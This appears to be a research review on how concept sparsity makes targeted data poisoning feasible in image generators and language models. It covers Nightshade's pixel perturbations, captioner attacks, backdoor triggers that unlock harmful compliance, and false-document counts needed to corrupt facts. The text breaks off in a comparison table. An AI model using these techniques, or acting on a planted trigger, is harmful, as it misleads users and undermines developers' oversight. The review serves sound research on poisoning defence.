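# Concept sparsity and targeted data poisoning in image, language and multimodal models

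## What concept sparsity is and how it was found in image generators

Concept sparsity means that most concepts each make up a tiny share of a training set, however large the set is. A collection of several hundred million captioned pictures can still hold very few of eggnog or tropical kingbirds. The idea comes from research on text-to-image generators, programs that make a picture from a written description. It helps explain the surprising finding that someone can add a few hundred doctored pictures to an enormous training set and make a model draw one subject wrongly while still drawing most others well.

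### How models learn and how poisoning works

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns from text or images that developers gather mostly from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent through fine-tuning on instructions, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Developers may also train an existing model further on newly collected data, which is called continual pretraining. This is common with image generators, whose new versions often build on old ones.

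Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Fact corruption replaces what the model produces about an existing subject for anyone who asks about it. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger (a word, a phrase or a visual pattern). In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give the example of a phrase that makes a language model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They add that ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

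The most plausible attacker on pretraining is someone who can only publish things on the web. This attacker chooses what to publish and how much, but cannot access the developer's computers, see the rest of the training data, or control which pages the developer collects. The amount of poison can be measured as the poison count, which is the absolute number of poisoned examples in the training data, or as the poison fraction, which is their share of the whole. Much of the debate about poisoning is over which measure matters. The clean count is the number of unpoisoned examples about the target. Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted.

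### Why size looked like protection

For years, the success of a poisoning attack seemed to depend on the fraction of the training data that was poisoned, which made attacks on large models look hopeless. Carlini and Terzis (2021) noted in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that comparable backdoor attacks on image classifiers had needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average. At the rates of older attacks, poisoning CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, would have meant tampering with a million pictures, which they called unrealistic.

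Research on language models made the same assumption. Souly and colleagues describe earlier pretraining studies that gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, 0.1% in one case. The largest model in their own experiments learned from 260 billion tokens (word fragments), so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length they used as poison. Since developers train larger models on more data, an attacker would need more poisoned documents with each generation. Many people therefore believed that huge datasets made image generators naturally robust, as Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) recall in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

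Some results had already suggested otherwise. Carlini and Terzis got CLIP-style models to misclassify one chosen picture in 40% of their trials by poisoning three of 3 million training examples. Their backdoor, a small checkerboard patch that changed the label of any picture carrying it, worked half the time with about 300 poisoned images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) considered an attacker who, unlike theirs, can't control the captions. This attacker spends $1,000 on web domains that host images in LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned pictures, and swaps the pictures behind the existing captions. In a simulation, swapping 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, flipped the label of the targeted picture 60% of the time.

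These targets were unusually easy, though, because almost no clean training data competed with the poison. A misclassification attack of this kind targets one picture, and very little else in the training data bears directly on how the model should label it. Similarly, clean photographs do not have a checkerboard patch in the corner. An attack on the word "dog" looks much harder, because the poison has to compete with every clean picture of a dog in the training set.

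### Counting the dogs

The Nightshade study, which Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in October 2023, examined LAION-Aesthetic, a set of about 600 million image-caption pairs of the kind used to train the open image generator Stable Diffusion. The study treated words in the captions, such as "dog", as concepts and measured how common each one was in two ways.

Word frequency is the share of image-caption pairs whose caption contains a given word. "Dog" appears in about 0.1% of them, or some 600,000 pairs, even though dogs are a popular subject. For over 92% of concepts, the share is below 0.04%, or 240,000 pairs.

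Semantic frequency also counts the pairs about related terms. A model trained on many images of puppies learns something about dogs, even if the captions don't include the word "dog". A word that is rare in captions can therefore have a semantic frequency much higher than its word frequency, and semantic frequency is the fairer measure of what an attacker has to overcome.

According to the study's published abstract, a specific concept generally has thousands of training samples, far fewer than 240,000. The two figures are partly compatible, since 240,000 is a ceiling and many rarer concepts must fall well below it. But "thousands" understates the count for "dog" and many other subjects that people ask image generators to draw. A concept can be sparse, meaning it makes up a tiny share of the data, and still have hundreds of thousands of unpoisoned examples.

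In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) independently found a similar pattern in five image-text datasets, including LAION-Aesthetics. They searched for 4,029 concepts in the captions and used an image-tagging model to look for them in the pictures. Their main counts include only pairs in which both the caption and the picture contained the concept. More than two thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequency relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts also tended to be rare across datasets. Among the four datasets they compared, correlations in concept frequency ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though the compilers had collected and filtered their material in very different ways. A developer who switches from one web crawl to another should therefore expect mostly the same concepts to be rare.

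They also found that the quality of a model's output on a concept improves linearly only as the number of examples grows exponentially. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Models therefore learn rare concepts poorly even without an attack.

Caption counts, moreover, tend to flatter the clean count. Udandarao and colleagues found no concept in common between caption and picture in 14% of the LAION-Aesthetics pairs. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, who counted famous faces and art styles in the training data of Stable Diffusion, found the person or style in only about 60% of the images whose caption mentioned it. Some of the 600,000 "dog" pairs presumably show no dog. (Other pictures show dogs that no caption mentions, so the error runs both ways.)

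### Corrupting one word

The crudest way to poison the concept "dog" is to caption ordinary pictures of cats as dogs. Shan and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 such mislabeled samples could corrupt a concept. They tested this on two types of model, and the meaning of the result depends heavily on which type was attacked.

One was a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. It was trained from scratch on about a million captioned images, including an average of about 2,260 clean images semantically related to each concept under attack. With 500 mislabelled images added, the model drew the wrong thing about four times in five, and with 1,000 it did so more than nine times in ten. The attack worked even though the related clean images outnumbered the mislabelled ones. The abstract's "thousands" is accurate only in this setting.

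The other three models, Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd, were already trained. They had learned each concept from far more related images, about 986,000 on average. Even so, 750 poisoned images per concept gave a success rate of around 85%, and 1,000 raised it above 90%.

The researchers introduced the 1,000 bad pictures after the model had already trained on nearly a million good ones. They continued its training on 100,000 further clean pairs with the poison mixed in. If a typical target was as common in those pairs as in the original data, the update held only about 160 related clean images for it, and the poison outnumbered them several times over. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a poisoned update can overwrite something a model had learned well, which is a real danger where developers keep updating their models with newly scraped data. It is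 much weaker evidence that 1,000 bad pictures scattered through an original training run would outweigh a million good ones.

In these experiments, sparser concepts were easier to poison, and the attack's success correlated more strongly with semantic frequency than with word frequency.

Verma and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion needs 200 to 600 images of a face or an art style before it can imitate it recognisably. Retraining a model for each image count would have cost millions of dollars, so they compared hundreds of people and styles within already trained models. Their estimate assumes that every image contributes equally. If a few hundred pictures can teach a generator a new face, it is less surprising that a few hundred can teach it a wrong meaning for "dog". The comparison is limited, though, because a new face has no established meaning to displace.

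### From mislabelling to Nightshade

A cat with the caption "dog" is easy to catch. Nightshade, the optimised attack that gave the study its name, hides the mismatch and gets by with fewer samples. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how it works. The attacker picks a target concept, say dogs, and an unrelated one, say cats, and has an image generator produce a picture of a cat. Then the attacker takes a real, correctly captioned picture of a dog and alters its pixels very slightly, so that the image encoder (the component that converts pictures into the numbers a generator learns from) gives nearly the same output as it does for the cat. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that will

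minimise Dist(F(x + δ), F(a)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the dog picture, a is the generated cat, F is the encoder, and ε is a limit that keeps the change too small for people to notice. A person who checks the result sees a dog labelled "dog". The model in training receives the features of a cat with the label "dog". Developers normally leave the encoder fixed while they train the rest of the generator, as Ding and colleagues explain, so the training itself does not correct the deception.

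About 50 to 100 of these samples had the same effect as 500 to 1,000 mislabelled ones. The study attributes much of this reduction to consistency. The generated cats are typical and resemble one another, so each poisoned sample pushes the model in the same direction. Unpoisoned pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose, lighting and background, so what the model learns from one partly conflicts with what it learns from the next.

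Poison aimed at "dog" also damages neighbouring concepts such as "puppy" and "wolf", which share much of the same internal representation. When attackers poison enough separate concepts at once, the model stops producing coherent pictures even for prompts that nobody targeted. The Nightshade study observed this collapse but didn't explain it. Ding and colleagues, from the same laboratory, offered a theory in which training amounts to fitting a map of words onto a map of visual features. They proved that the difficulty of the fit, as they measure it, rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that past some point no practical model can achieve the fit, and the model ends up with a distorted compromise. Their proof doesn't address how many clean examples would keep any one concept safe.

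### What has changed since 2023

Simple mislabelling has since become much less effective. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 text-to-image models and found that, since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, every model with a documented captioning method has been trained on captions written by a vision-language model, a program that describes images in words. If a picture of a cat is captioned "dog", the program replaces the caption with "cat", which removes the poison. Nightshade images remain poisoned after this step because the captioner still describes a dog. But the attacker has to know the target model's encoder, and Wu and colleagues expect samples made for one model to have little effect on others.

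Their own approach was to attack the captioner by altering pictures imperceptibly, so that it would describe a statue, for instance, as a cat. Three open captioning models gave the intended wrong caption to between 71% and 93% of the altered pictures, and a version of the attack succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial services from Google and Microsoft. After fine-tuning on 125 such pictures per concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and the newer FLUX failed to draw the requested subject in 94% to 99% of cases.

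These conditions favoured the attacker. The fine-tuning set had 12,500 pairs, and the researchers poisoned 25 concepts at once, so a quarter of the data was poison. Each concept's poison made up 1% of the set, ten times the share that "dog" has in LAION-Aesthetic. The targets also came from the 100 most common concepts in the data, which leaves rare subjects untested. One training run from scratch used proportionally less poison, about 2.5% of some 500,000 pairs, and reached 97%, but even that share is far more than someone who only publishes pictures could supply to a web-scale dataset.

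Artists who do not want AI companies to train on their work have adopted Nightshade. The University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that people had downloaded it and a sister program, Glaze, almost nine million times in total. The same report describes a countermeasure called LightShed, which recognised Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and removed the alterations. Martin and colleagues trace the weakness to the regular structure of the altered pixels, which makes them detectable even where people cannot see them. Such a filter removes one kind of poison but adds no clean images, so the concept remains as sparse in the training data as before.

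### Two claims in one study

The Nightshade study makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a concept with few clean training examples can be attacked with few poisoned ones, because there is little clean data to counteract them. The second is that poisoned examples that all push the model in the same direction can outweigh a larger number of clean examples that vary.

Both may be true, but they lead to different expectations. If the number of clean samples determines how much poison is needed, corrupting a famous subject should take far more poison than corrupting an obscure one, and a developer could protect a subject by adding good material about it. If consistency matters more, fame protects a subject less, and a modest number of poison samples might be enough for almost any target.

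The experiments on images are inconclusive. The greater vulnerability of sparse concepts favours the first claim. Nightshade needed roughly a tenth as many poisoned samples as plain mislabelling, which supports the second. The tests on finished models are harder to interpret, because the poison was added last, in a small set of data with few examples of its target.

The answer also may not apply to other kinds of model. Some facts appear in only a handful of a language model's training documents, which would make them far sparser than "dog". Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. This finding fits the claim that a small and consistent poison count is enough, but it also fits the first claim, because a trigger phrase that hardly anyone else uses has a clean count near zero in a dataset of any size. An attacker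 who wants to change what a model says about a real person, a medicine or a software library has to compete with honest documents on the same subject, and there may be only a few of these or millions. It therefore remains unclear which of the two claims holds for language models, code models and assistants that take in images along with text.

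## How few documents language models see about most facts

In text, the closest counterpart to an image concept such as "dog" is a fact that links two entities, such as the fact that Dante was born in Florence. The number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence is a better measure of how well a model could learn his birthplace than the number that mention Florence, since most pages about the city don't mention him. For most facts, the number of documents that mention both entities is small, no matter how large the training set is.

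Researchers often use the term long-tail knowledge for facts that appear in few training documents. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) surveyed the field in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and found no agreed definition. They sort such knowledge by why it is rare. Some of it belongs to languages and dialects with little written text, some to cultures with a small presence online, and some to specialist fields such as rare diseases or the procedures of lower courts. Some concerns very recent events, about which a model has seen little or nothing, or history that people rarely discuss on the modern web.

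### Counting relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, devised a way to count the documents about a given fact in real training sets. They first used an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and matches each one to an entry in a knowledge base, to list the documents in which each entity appeared. They ran it on five training sets, the largest being the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of mostly English text. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

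They then ran the linker on trivia questions and reduced each question to two entities. For the answer, they chose the most common entity among the accepted answers. For the question, they chose whichever entity appeared most often alongside that answer in the training data. "In what city was the poet Dante born?" became the pair Dante Alighieri and Florence. If D(q) is the set of documents that mention the question entity and D(a) is the set that mention the answer entity, the number of relevant documents is

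n(q, a) = |D(q) ∩ D(a)|,

the number of documents in both sets.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. To see how often this happens, the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 questions. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful, which gives the method a precision of about 60%. So if a fact has 1,000 relevant documents, only about 330 may state it. The researchers also discarded every question with a count of zero, assuming that the linker had made a mistake, so their results leave out the rarest facts.

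Counting the documents that mention both entities in a question still predicted a model's accuracy much better than counting the documents for either entity separately. When fewer than five documents mentioned both entities, the separate counts did not correlate with accuracy.

### What the counts predicted

The largest model in the study was BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its accuracy on one set of trivia questions rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000. On average, accuracy rose about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, much like the slow gains with frequency in image models. The questions with the fewest relevant documents were not simply harder, since people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on them.

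To test whether the relevant documents caused the accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus. They sampled 100 questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the difference was small because the first model had done badly on those too. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall.

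Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, intervened more precisely on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and copies of the models saved partway through training. They picked facts that a model had learned during one short stretch of training, replaced the documents from that stretch that mentioned both entities in a fact, and ran the stretch again. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentioned either entity, which was 17% to 44% of the data. A model apparently learns part of a fact from documents that never state it, or from earlier training text. Counting the documents that mention both entities can therefore underestimate the honest material that an attacker has to overcome, though it can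 also overestimate it when documents mention both names but not the fact.

As with image datasets, training on a different corpus would not help much, because mostly the same facts are rare in each. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the same trivia questions by number of relevant documents in each of five training sets, and the rank correlations between sets ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

They also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions as well as people do. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of BLOOM's size, and they extrapolated from that trend. They give the required size as a quadrillion parameters in their introduction, but as more than 10^18 (a quintillion) in their detailed analysis. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest model they tested. The estimate was a reasonable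 warning in 2023, but it is not a forecast of what models can learn today, because it is based on a single family of models and cannot account for better data or training methods.

### Rare facts in newer models

Later models know much more, but the gap between famous and obscure subjects has persisted in tests. In *CoLoTa*, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) rewrote true-or-false questions about well-known people and places to be about obscure ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, fell from 86–88% to 67–68% on questions and from 93% to 71–73% on claims, where random guessing would score about 50%. Badhe and colleagues describe post-training as a source of hedging and refusals on obscure questions, but o1 still answered at least 94% of the time. Because o1 is now several generations old, its scores can't be used to estimate how many of these facts a current frontier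 model knows.

*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that looks up information before answering questions about pictures. The system was right 74.3% of the time about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2% of the time about those with fewer than 100. Retrieval makes up for some missing knowledge, but reference collections also have gaps.

Researchers can study this more closely in small open models, because they can search all the training data. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia, in which they had labelled the entities mentioned in every passage. The number of passages containing both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than page views did. The larger of these models learned common facts better but improved little on facts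 with fewer than 100 such passages. OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on roughly a thousand times as much text, correctly answered 74% of the questions about frequently paired entities but only 13.9% of the whole question set, which consists mostly of rare facts.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Counts in natural text cannot show exactly how many times a model must read a fact to learn it, because many of the counted documents do not state the fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids this problem with an experiment that inserted fictional facts into the training data of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy climbed quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. These models learned considerably faster than those Kandpal and colleagues studied, probably because every inserted passage stated its fact.

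These models were very small, so 300 is not a general threshold. BLOOM-176B got a quarter of the questions right with about ten relevant documents, though some of those answers may have been good guesses.

The timing of exposures also matters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers inserted fictional facts during pretraining and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised that probability slightly, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. Gottesman and colleagues also found that their model learned some facts from ten or fewer passages and forgot others that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

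### A worked example

Suppose an attacker gets 100 false documents about a minor public figure, a mid-sized company or a capital city into a training set. Gottesman and colleagues counted the links in English Wikipedia to each of about 4.3 million entities, which give a rough idea of how many articles discuss each one. The table assigns each target to a plausible band for illustration, not from counts for particular people or firms.

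| Target | Links to it | Entities in this band | False documents per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor public figure | 2 to 10 | 2.2 million | 10 to 50 |
| Mid-sized company | 11 to 100 | 967,000 | 1 to 9 |
| Capital city | More than 1,000 | 13,000 | Fewer than 0.1 |

The same 100 documents would far outnumber the honest articles about the public figure, roughly match or outnumber those about the company, and be a small minority of those about the capital. Most entities are also obscure. Another 993,000 have a single link, about three quarters of all linked entities have ten or fewer, and only 0.3% have more than 1,000.

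Even fewer honest documents state any one fact. If ten articles mention both the public figure and a home town, and a third of them say the person was born there (the share Kandpal and colleagues found in their sample), only about three state the fact.

A web corpus contains far more text than Wikipedia, and the additional text is spread very unevenly across subjects. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted 441 million mentions of China in the OLMo 2 corpus, 211.5 million of France and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. The count for Luxembourg presumably includes many mentions of the capital, which has the same name. If each of the 100 false documents mentioned Luxembourg once, the existing mentions would outnumber the false ones by 68,000 to one. A minor figure would also have more mentions on the web than on Wikipedia,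 but no fixed ratio converts one count into the other.

Tools for making such counts directly have improved a great deal. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) used the search tool Infini-gram to index the entire 7.4-trillion-token training corpus of OLMo 3. Across 2,000 entities, the number of mentions had an average rank correlation of about 0.76 with Wikipedia page views. Among the 200 rarest entities of each type, the correlation was only 0.10. Restricting the range weakens any correlation, but among the 200 most common it was still 0.41. Page views are therefore a poor way to tell which obscure subjects have almost no coverage and which have some.

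Text searches also handle names poorly. "Buffalo" may refer to a city, an animal or a football team, and a page about the city may call it "the Queen City" instead. When Gottesman and colleagues added nicknames and other aliases to a simple text search, the share of correct results fell to as low as 27%.

Models can also fail when a question uses a less common name for its subject. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions using different names for each subject. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Accuracy depended on how common the name used was and, in many cases, also on how common the subject was across all its names. Even a well-covered subject can therefore have names that rarely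 appear in the training data.

### Is a poorly learned fact easy to corrupt?

A fact that few documents mention may be easier for an attacker to overwrite, because fewer accurate documents compete with the false ones. But a false claim that appears in ten documents is also rare, and the model has to learn it in the same way. Badhe and colleagues explain that the expected training signal for a fact is proportional to how often it appears in the data. Rare facts produce weak and irregular updates, which later training on more common material can overwrite. If this stops a model from remembering where an obscure politician was born, it should also make a false birthplace hard to remember.

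The attacker does have the advantage of controlling the wording. Every false document can state the claim directly and use the subject's usual name, whereas only about a third of the natural documents in Kandpal and colleagues' sample contained the answer. If the model learns equally from every document that states the claim, 100 planted documents might have as much effect as 300 natural ones. This is a reason to expect consistent poison to work well, as it did in image generators.

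Gottesman and colleagues put a false statement in a language model's prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked the model to complete a sentence about the same subject. The model was most likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. This seems to support the idea that weak knowledge is easy to override, but only by text in the prompt, because the model's parameters did not change. The experiment did not measure how many false documents in the training data would produce the same answer without a false statement in the prompt.

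Low accuracy also makes an attack harder to measure. If a model already gets 75% of a set of questions wrong, a wrong answer after poisoning does not prove that the poison worked. Researchers have to measure how much more often the model gives the attacker's planted answer than it did before. A model's answers are also not necessarily random when it does not know the fact. Chan and colleagues found that early in training, models asked which of two countries is larger tended to choose the one they had seen mentioned more often. A planted answer may have to compete with biases like this even where the model has never learned the truth.

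Larger models could be more or less vulnerable to poisoning, since a model that learns more from a few true documents may also learn more from a few false ones. The retraining experiments cannot settle this because they varied the number of true documents. Kandpal and colleagues removed them, while Nadkarni and colleagues removed them in some runs and added them in others. Researchers would have to train a model on both true and false documents, and vary the two counts separately, to find out whether ten false documents can outweigh three true ones.

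## Replacing facts about rare and well-known subjects

Two studies have tested fairly directly whether false documents corrupt obscure facts more easily than famous ones. Both took finished language models and trained them further on false statements. One found that errors rose more for obscure subjects, as concept sparsity would predict, while the other found that familiar facts shifted more. Differences in design can explain much of the disagreement, and neither study seems to have counted the accurate documents about each fact that its models had already been trained on.

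### One wrong detail per document

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, paired ten popular topics with ten obscure ones from the same fields. For example, they paired the chipmaker Nvidia with Lattice Semiconductor. They judged popularity by Google searches and Wikipedia page views.

A "poison pill" is a real article with one detail changed. A document about Nvidia might give the company's founding year as 1990 instead of 1993, place its headquarters in Sacramento instead of Santa Clara, or name Lisa Su as a co-founder instead of Jensen Huang. Every poisoned document about a target contains the same error and is otherwise accurate. The researchers produced polished, shortened and expanded versions of each document and turned them into question-and-answer pairs.

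They used these pairs to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, by a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Then they asked the model repeatedly about the altered detail and calculated

ΔE = (wrong answers / questions asked) − E_base,

where E_base is the error rate before the attack. With 200 poisoned samples, the error rate rose by 34.9 percentage points for popular topics and 53.6 for obscure ones. The researchers estimate that an obscure topic takes about 40% fewer poisoned samples for the same damage.

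Models already answer more questions about the obscure topics wrongly, which presumably left less room for errors to rise, so the true gap may be larger. But ΔE counts any wrong answer, not just the planted one. Fine-tuning alone can disturb weakly learned facts, and the study reports no comparison model trained on the same documents with correct details. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) included such a control in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. A model trained on false statements about capital cities lost 4.39 points on a broad knowledge test, but a copy trained on true statements lost nearly as much, 4.08 points.

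A 40% reduction in the poison needed is also smaller than concept sparsity might suggest. If the amount rose in proportion to the number of honest documents, Nvidia should have needed many times as much as Lattice. Their page views differ so much that the study plots them on a logarithmic scale. The order of training probably explains part of why the reduction wasn't larger. The poison came last, as in the tests on finished image generators, so the honest documents could counter it only through what the model had retained from them.

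The damage was hard to notice. The model's score on MMLU, the same broad knowledge test, fell only from 68.3 to 67.6 after 200 samples. The researchers also asked 200 people to tell real facts from altered ones, and the participants were right 44% of the time. They did better on popular topics than on obscure ones, so human reviewers may also catch fewer errors about obscure subjects.

### Adding clean text

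An attacker who publishes poisoned text on the web can't expect a model to train on that text alone. Peng and colleagues therefore mixed their poisoned samples with text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, at ratios of 49 or 99 clean samples to each poisoned one. The damage shrank, but obscure topics remained more vulnerable than popular ones. At 99 to 1, errors rose by at most about 20 points for popular topics and 35 for obscure ones, even with 250 poisoned samples.

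These tests show that a poison fraction of 1% or 2% can still do harm in fine-tuning, but they don't measure how well accurate documents about a fact protect it. At 99 to 1, 200 poisoned samples are mixed with 19,800 clean ones, and almost none of the clean samples are likely to give the founding date of Nvidia or Lattice. A developer who wanted to protect that date would add documents that state it correctly, which the study did not test.

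### Why consistent errors add up

Peng and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified picture of how a language model stores facts. One layer of the model acts as a matrix W that turns a key k (the internal representation of a question, say about Nvidia's founding year) into a value (the representation of the answer). Training on an example with the false answer v_p changes the matrix by

ΔW = γ(v_p − Wk)kᵀ,

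where γ sets the size of the training step. When the same question comes up again, the output has moved towards the false answer by γ‖k‖²(v_p − Wk). All the poison pills for a target have nearly the same key and the same false answer, so their effects add up. If every document gave a different false year, the changes would point in different directions and cancel. The study treats this cancellation as almost complete, which seems too strong, because every wrong year still pulls the output away from 1993.

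The researchers compared the pills with two messier attacks. One made random changes in several places in a document, and the other combined the targeted change with noise elsewhere. When clean and poisoned text were mixed 99 to 1, the pills raised errors on popular topics by about a third more than the first attack and a quarter more than the second. On obscure topics the margins were 65% and 53%. Without clean text, the pills needed 14% to 17% fewer samples than the messier attacks, a much smaller saving than Nightshade made over plain mislabelling. Consistency was not the only difference between the pills and the messier attacks, which also corrupted other details.

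The same equation can describe a case the study doesn't work out, in which the model trains on honest and false documents about the same fact together. If n honest documents give the answer v_c and m false ones give v_p, the total squared error is smallest when

Wk = (n·v_c + m·v_p) / (n + m).

The output is then an average of the true and false claims, weighted by the number of documents that state each. Poisoned pictures of dogs had an advantage because real ones vary so much, whereas true statements of a founding year all agree, so consistency helps false statements only against other errors. On this simple account, 100 false documents would overwhelm three true ones but barely change the output for a fact that a million documents state correctly.

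An experiment with models trained from scratch supports part of this account. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) built a set of 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. Copying the frequencies in the data would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a rule. The small shortfall from 50% came from differences in length.

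The model therefore somewhat preferred the truth to scattered errors, but not to consistent ones. Models with up to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly. When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. The result also held for Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, where the model still slightly preferred the correct solution. The balance between true and false examples strongly affected the results in this experiment, but these models are small, and a rule that applies to thousands of problems gives a model more to learn from than a single false date.

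### Size, compression and neighbouring topics

Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons why popular facts were harder to corrupt. One is that a model may store a fact in several places if it appears often in the training data, so an attack damages some copies and leaves others working. If so, smaller models should be easier to corrupt, and the researchers found that they were. Errors rose 37% more in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models than in 70- and 72-billion-parameter versions on popular topics, and 64% more on obscure ones.

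Compressed models were also more vulnerable. Developers made Minitron-8B by removing parts of a larger model and training the rest to imitate the original. With 200 poisoned samples, its errors rose 17.6% more than those of the 15-billion-parameter version on popular topics and 25.5% more on obscure ones. But Minitron-8B is about half the size, so this comparison can't separate the effect of compression from that of scale. The researchers also cut nine layers out of Qwen2-72B, which shrank it by only an eighth, and it too became easier to corrupt. This is better evidence for redundancy, although removing whole layers may weaken a model's knowledge in general.

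The other suggested reason is that Nvidia shares many contexts with other well-known companies, and these associations may help a model recover the right answer when part of what it has stored is damaged. But associations also spread damage, just as poison aimed at "dog" also damaged "puppy" and "wolf". In the matrix picture, a change made for one key affects another in proportion to how much the two keys overlap. When errors about Nvidia rose by about 42 points, errors about its rival AMD rose by about 15, although no poisoned document targeted AMD. Attacks on obscure topics spread much less. Poisoning a popular topic and its well-known neighbour together was 26% more effective than poisoning the popular topic alone, while obscure topics showed no such gain. An attacker may therefore be able to corrupt a model's answers about a famous subject partly by poisoning related subjects.

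### A study in which familiar facts shifted more

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied continual pretraining instead of fine-tuning. They paired each of 52 general-knowledge facts with a plausible false version, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France, or the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal. They wrote both versions in the styles of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic texts. Then they trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the statements were false.

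At 10% poisoning, the models gave the planted answer to between 5% and 9% of questions. At 50%, they gave it to between 27% and 33%. At 90% and 100%, the share was above 55% for every model size and reached about 64% for the largest. The abstract's claim that moderate poisoning of 50% to 100% flips more than 55% of responses therefore holds only at the upper end of that range. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed fairly steady, so the poison mostly replaced right answers with planted ones rather than making the models vaguer.

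The training set contained only statements about the tested facts, so its poison fraction is also the share of false statements about each target. The study's training settings imply roughly 900 statements per fact, if they were evenly spread. At 10% poison, each fact had about 90 false statements and 800 true ones, and few answers changed. At 50%, the models still gave the planted answer less than a third of the time, probably in part because of what they had already learned. As in Krestnikov's experiment, clean text about the target seems to have protected against the poison.

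The changes often came suddenly. A model would keep preferring the right answer for a long stretch of training and then switch within a few checkpoints. With entirely false data, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or some 75 false statements per fact. After a few hundred steps, models could also defend the planted answers. One explained that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". (It has two.)

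Churina and colleagues report that concrete, high-frequency facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found. Churina and colleagues' largest model gave the most planted answers, which is also the opposite of Peng and colleagues' result, although the ranges of model size in the two studies barely overlap.

### What could explain the disagreement

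| | Peng and colleagues | Churina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | LoRA fine-tuning on questions and answers | Continual pretraining on varied prose |
| Targets | Ten popular and ten obscure topics | 52 general-knowledge facts |
| Basis for calling a target popular | Searches and page views | Apparently the type of question |
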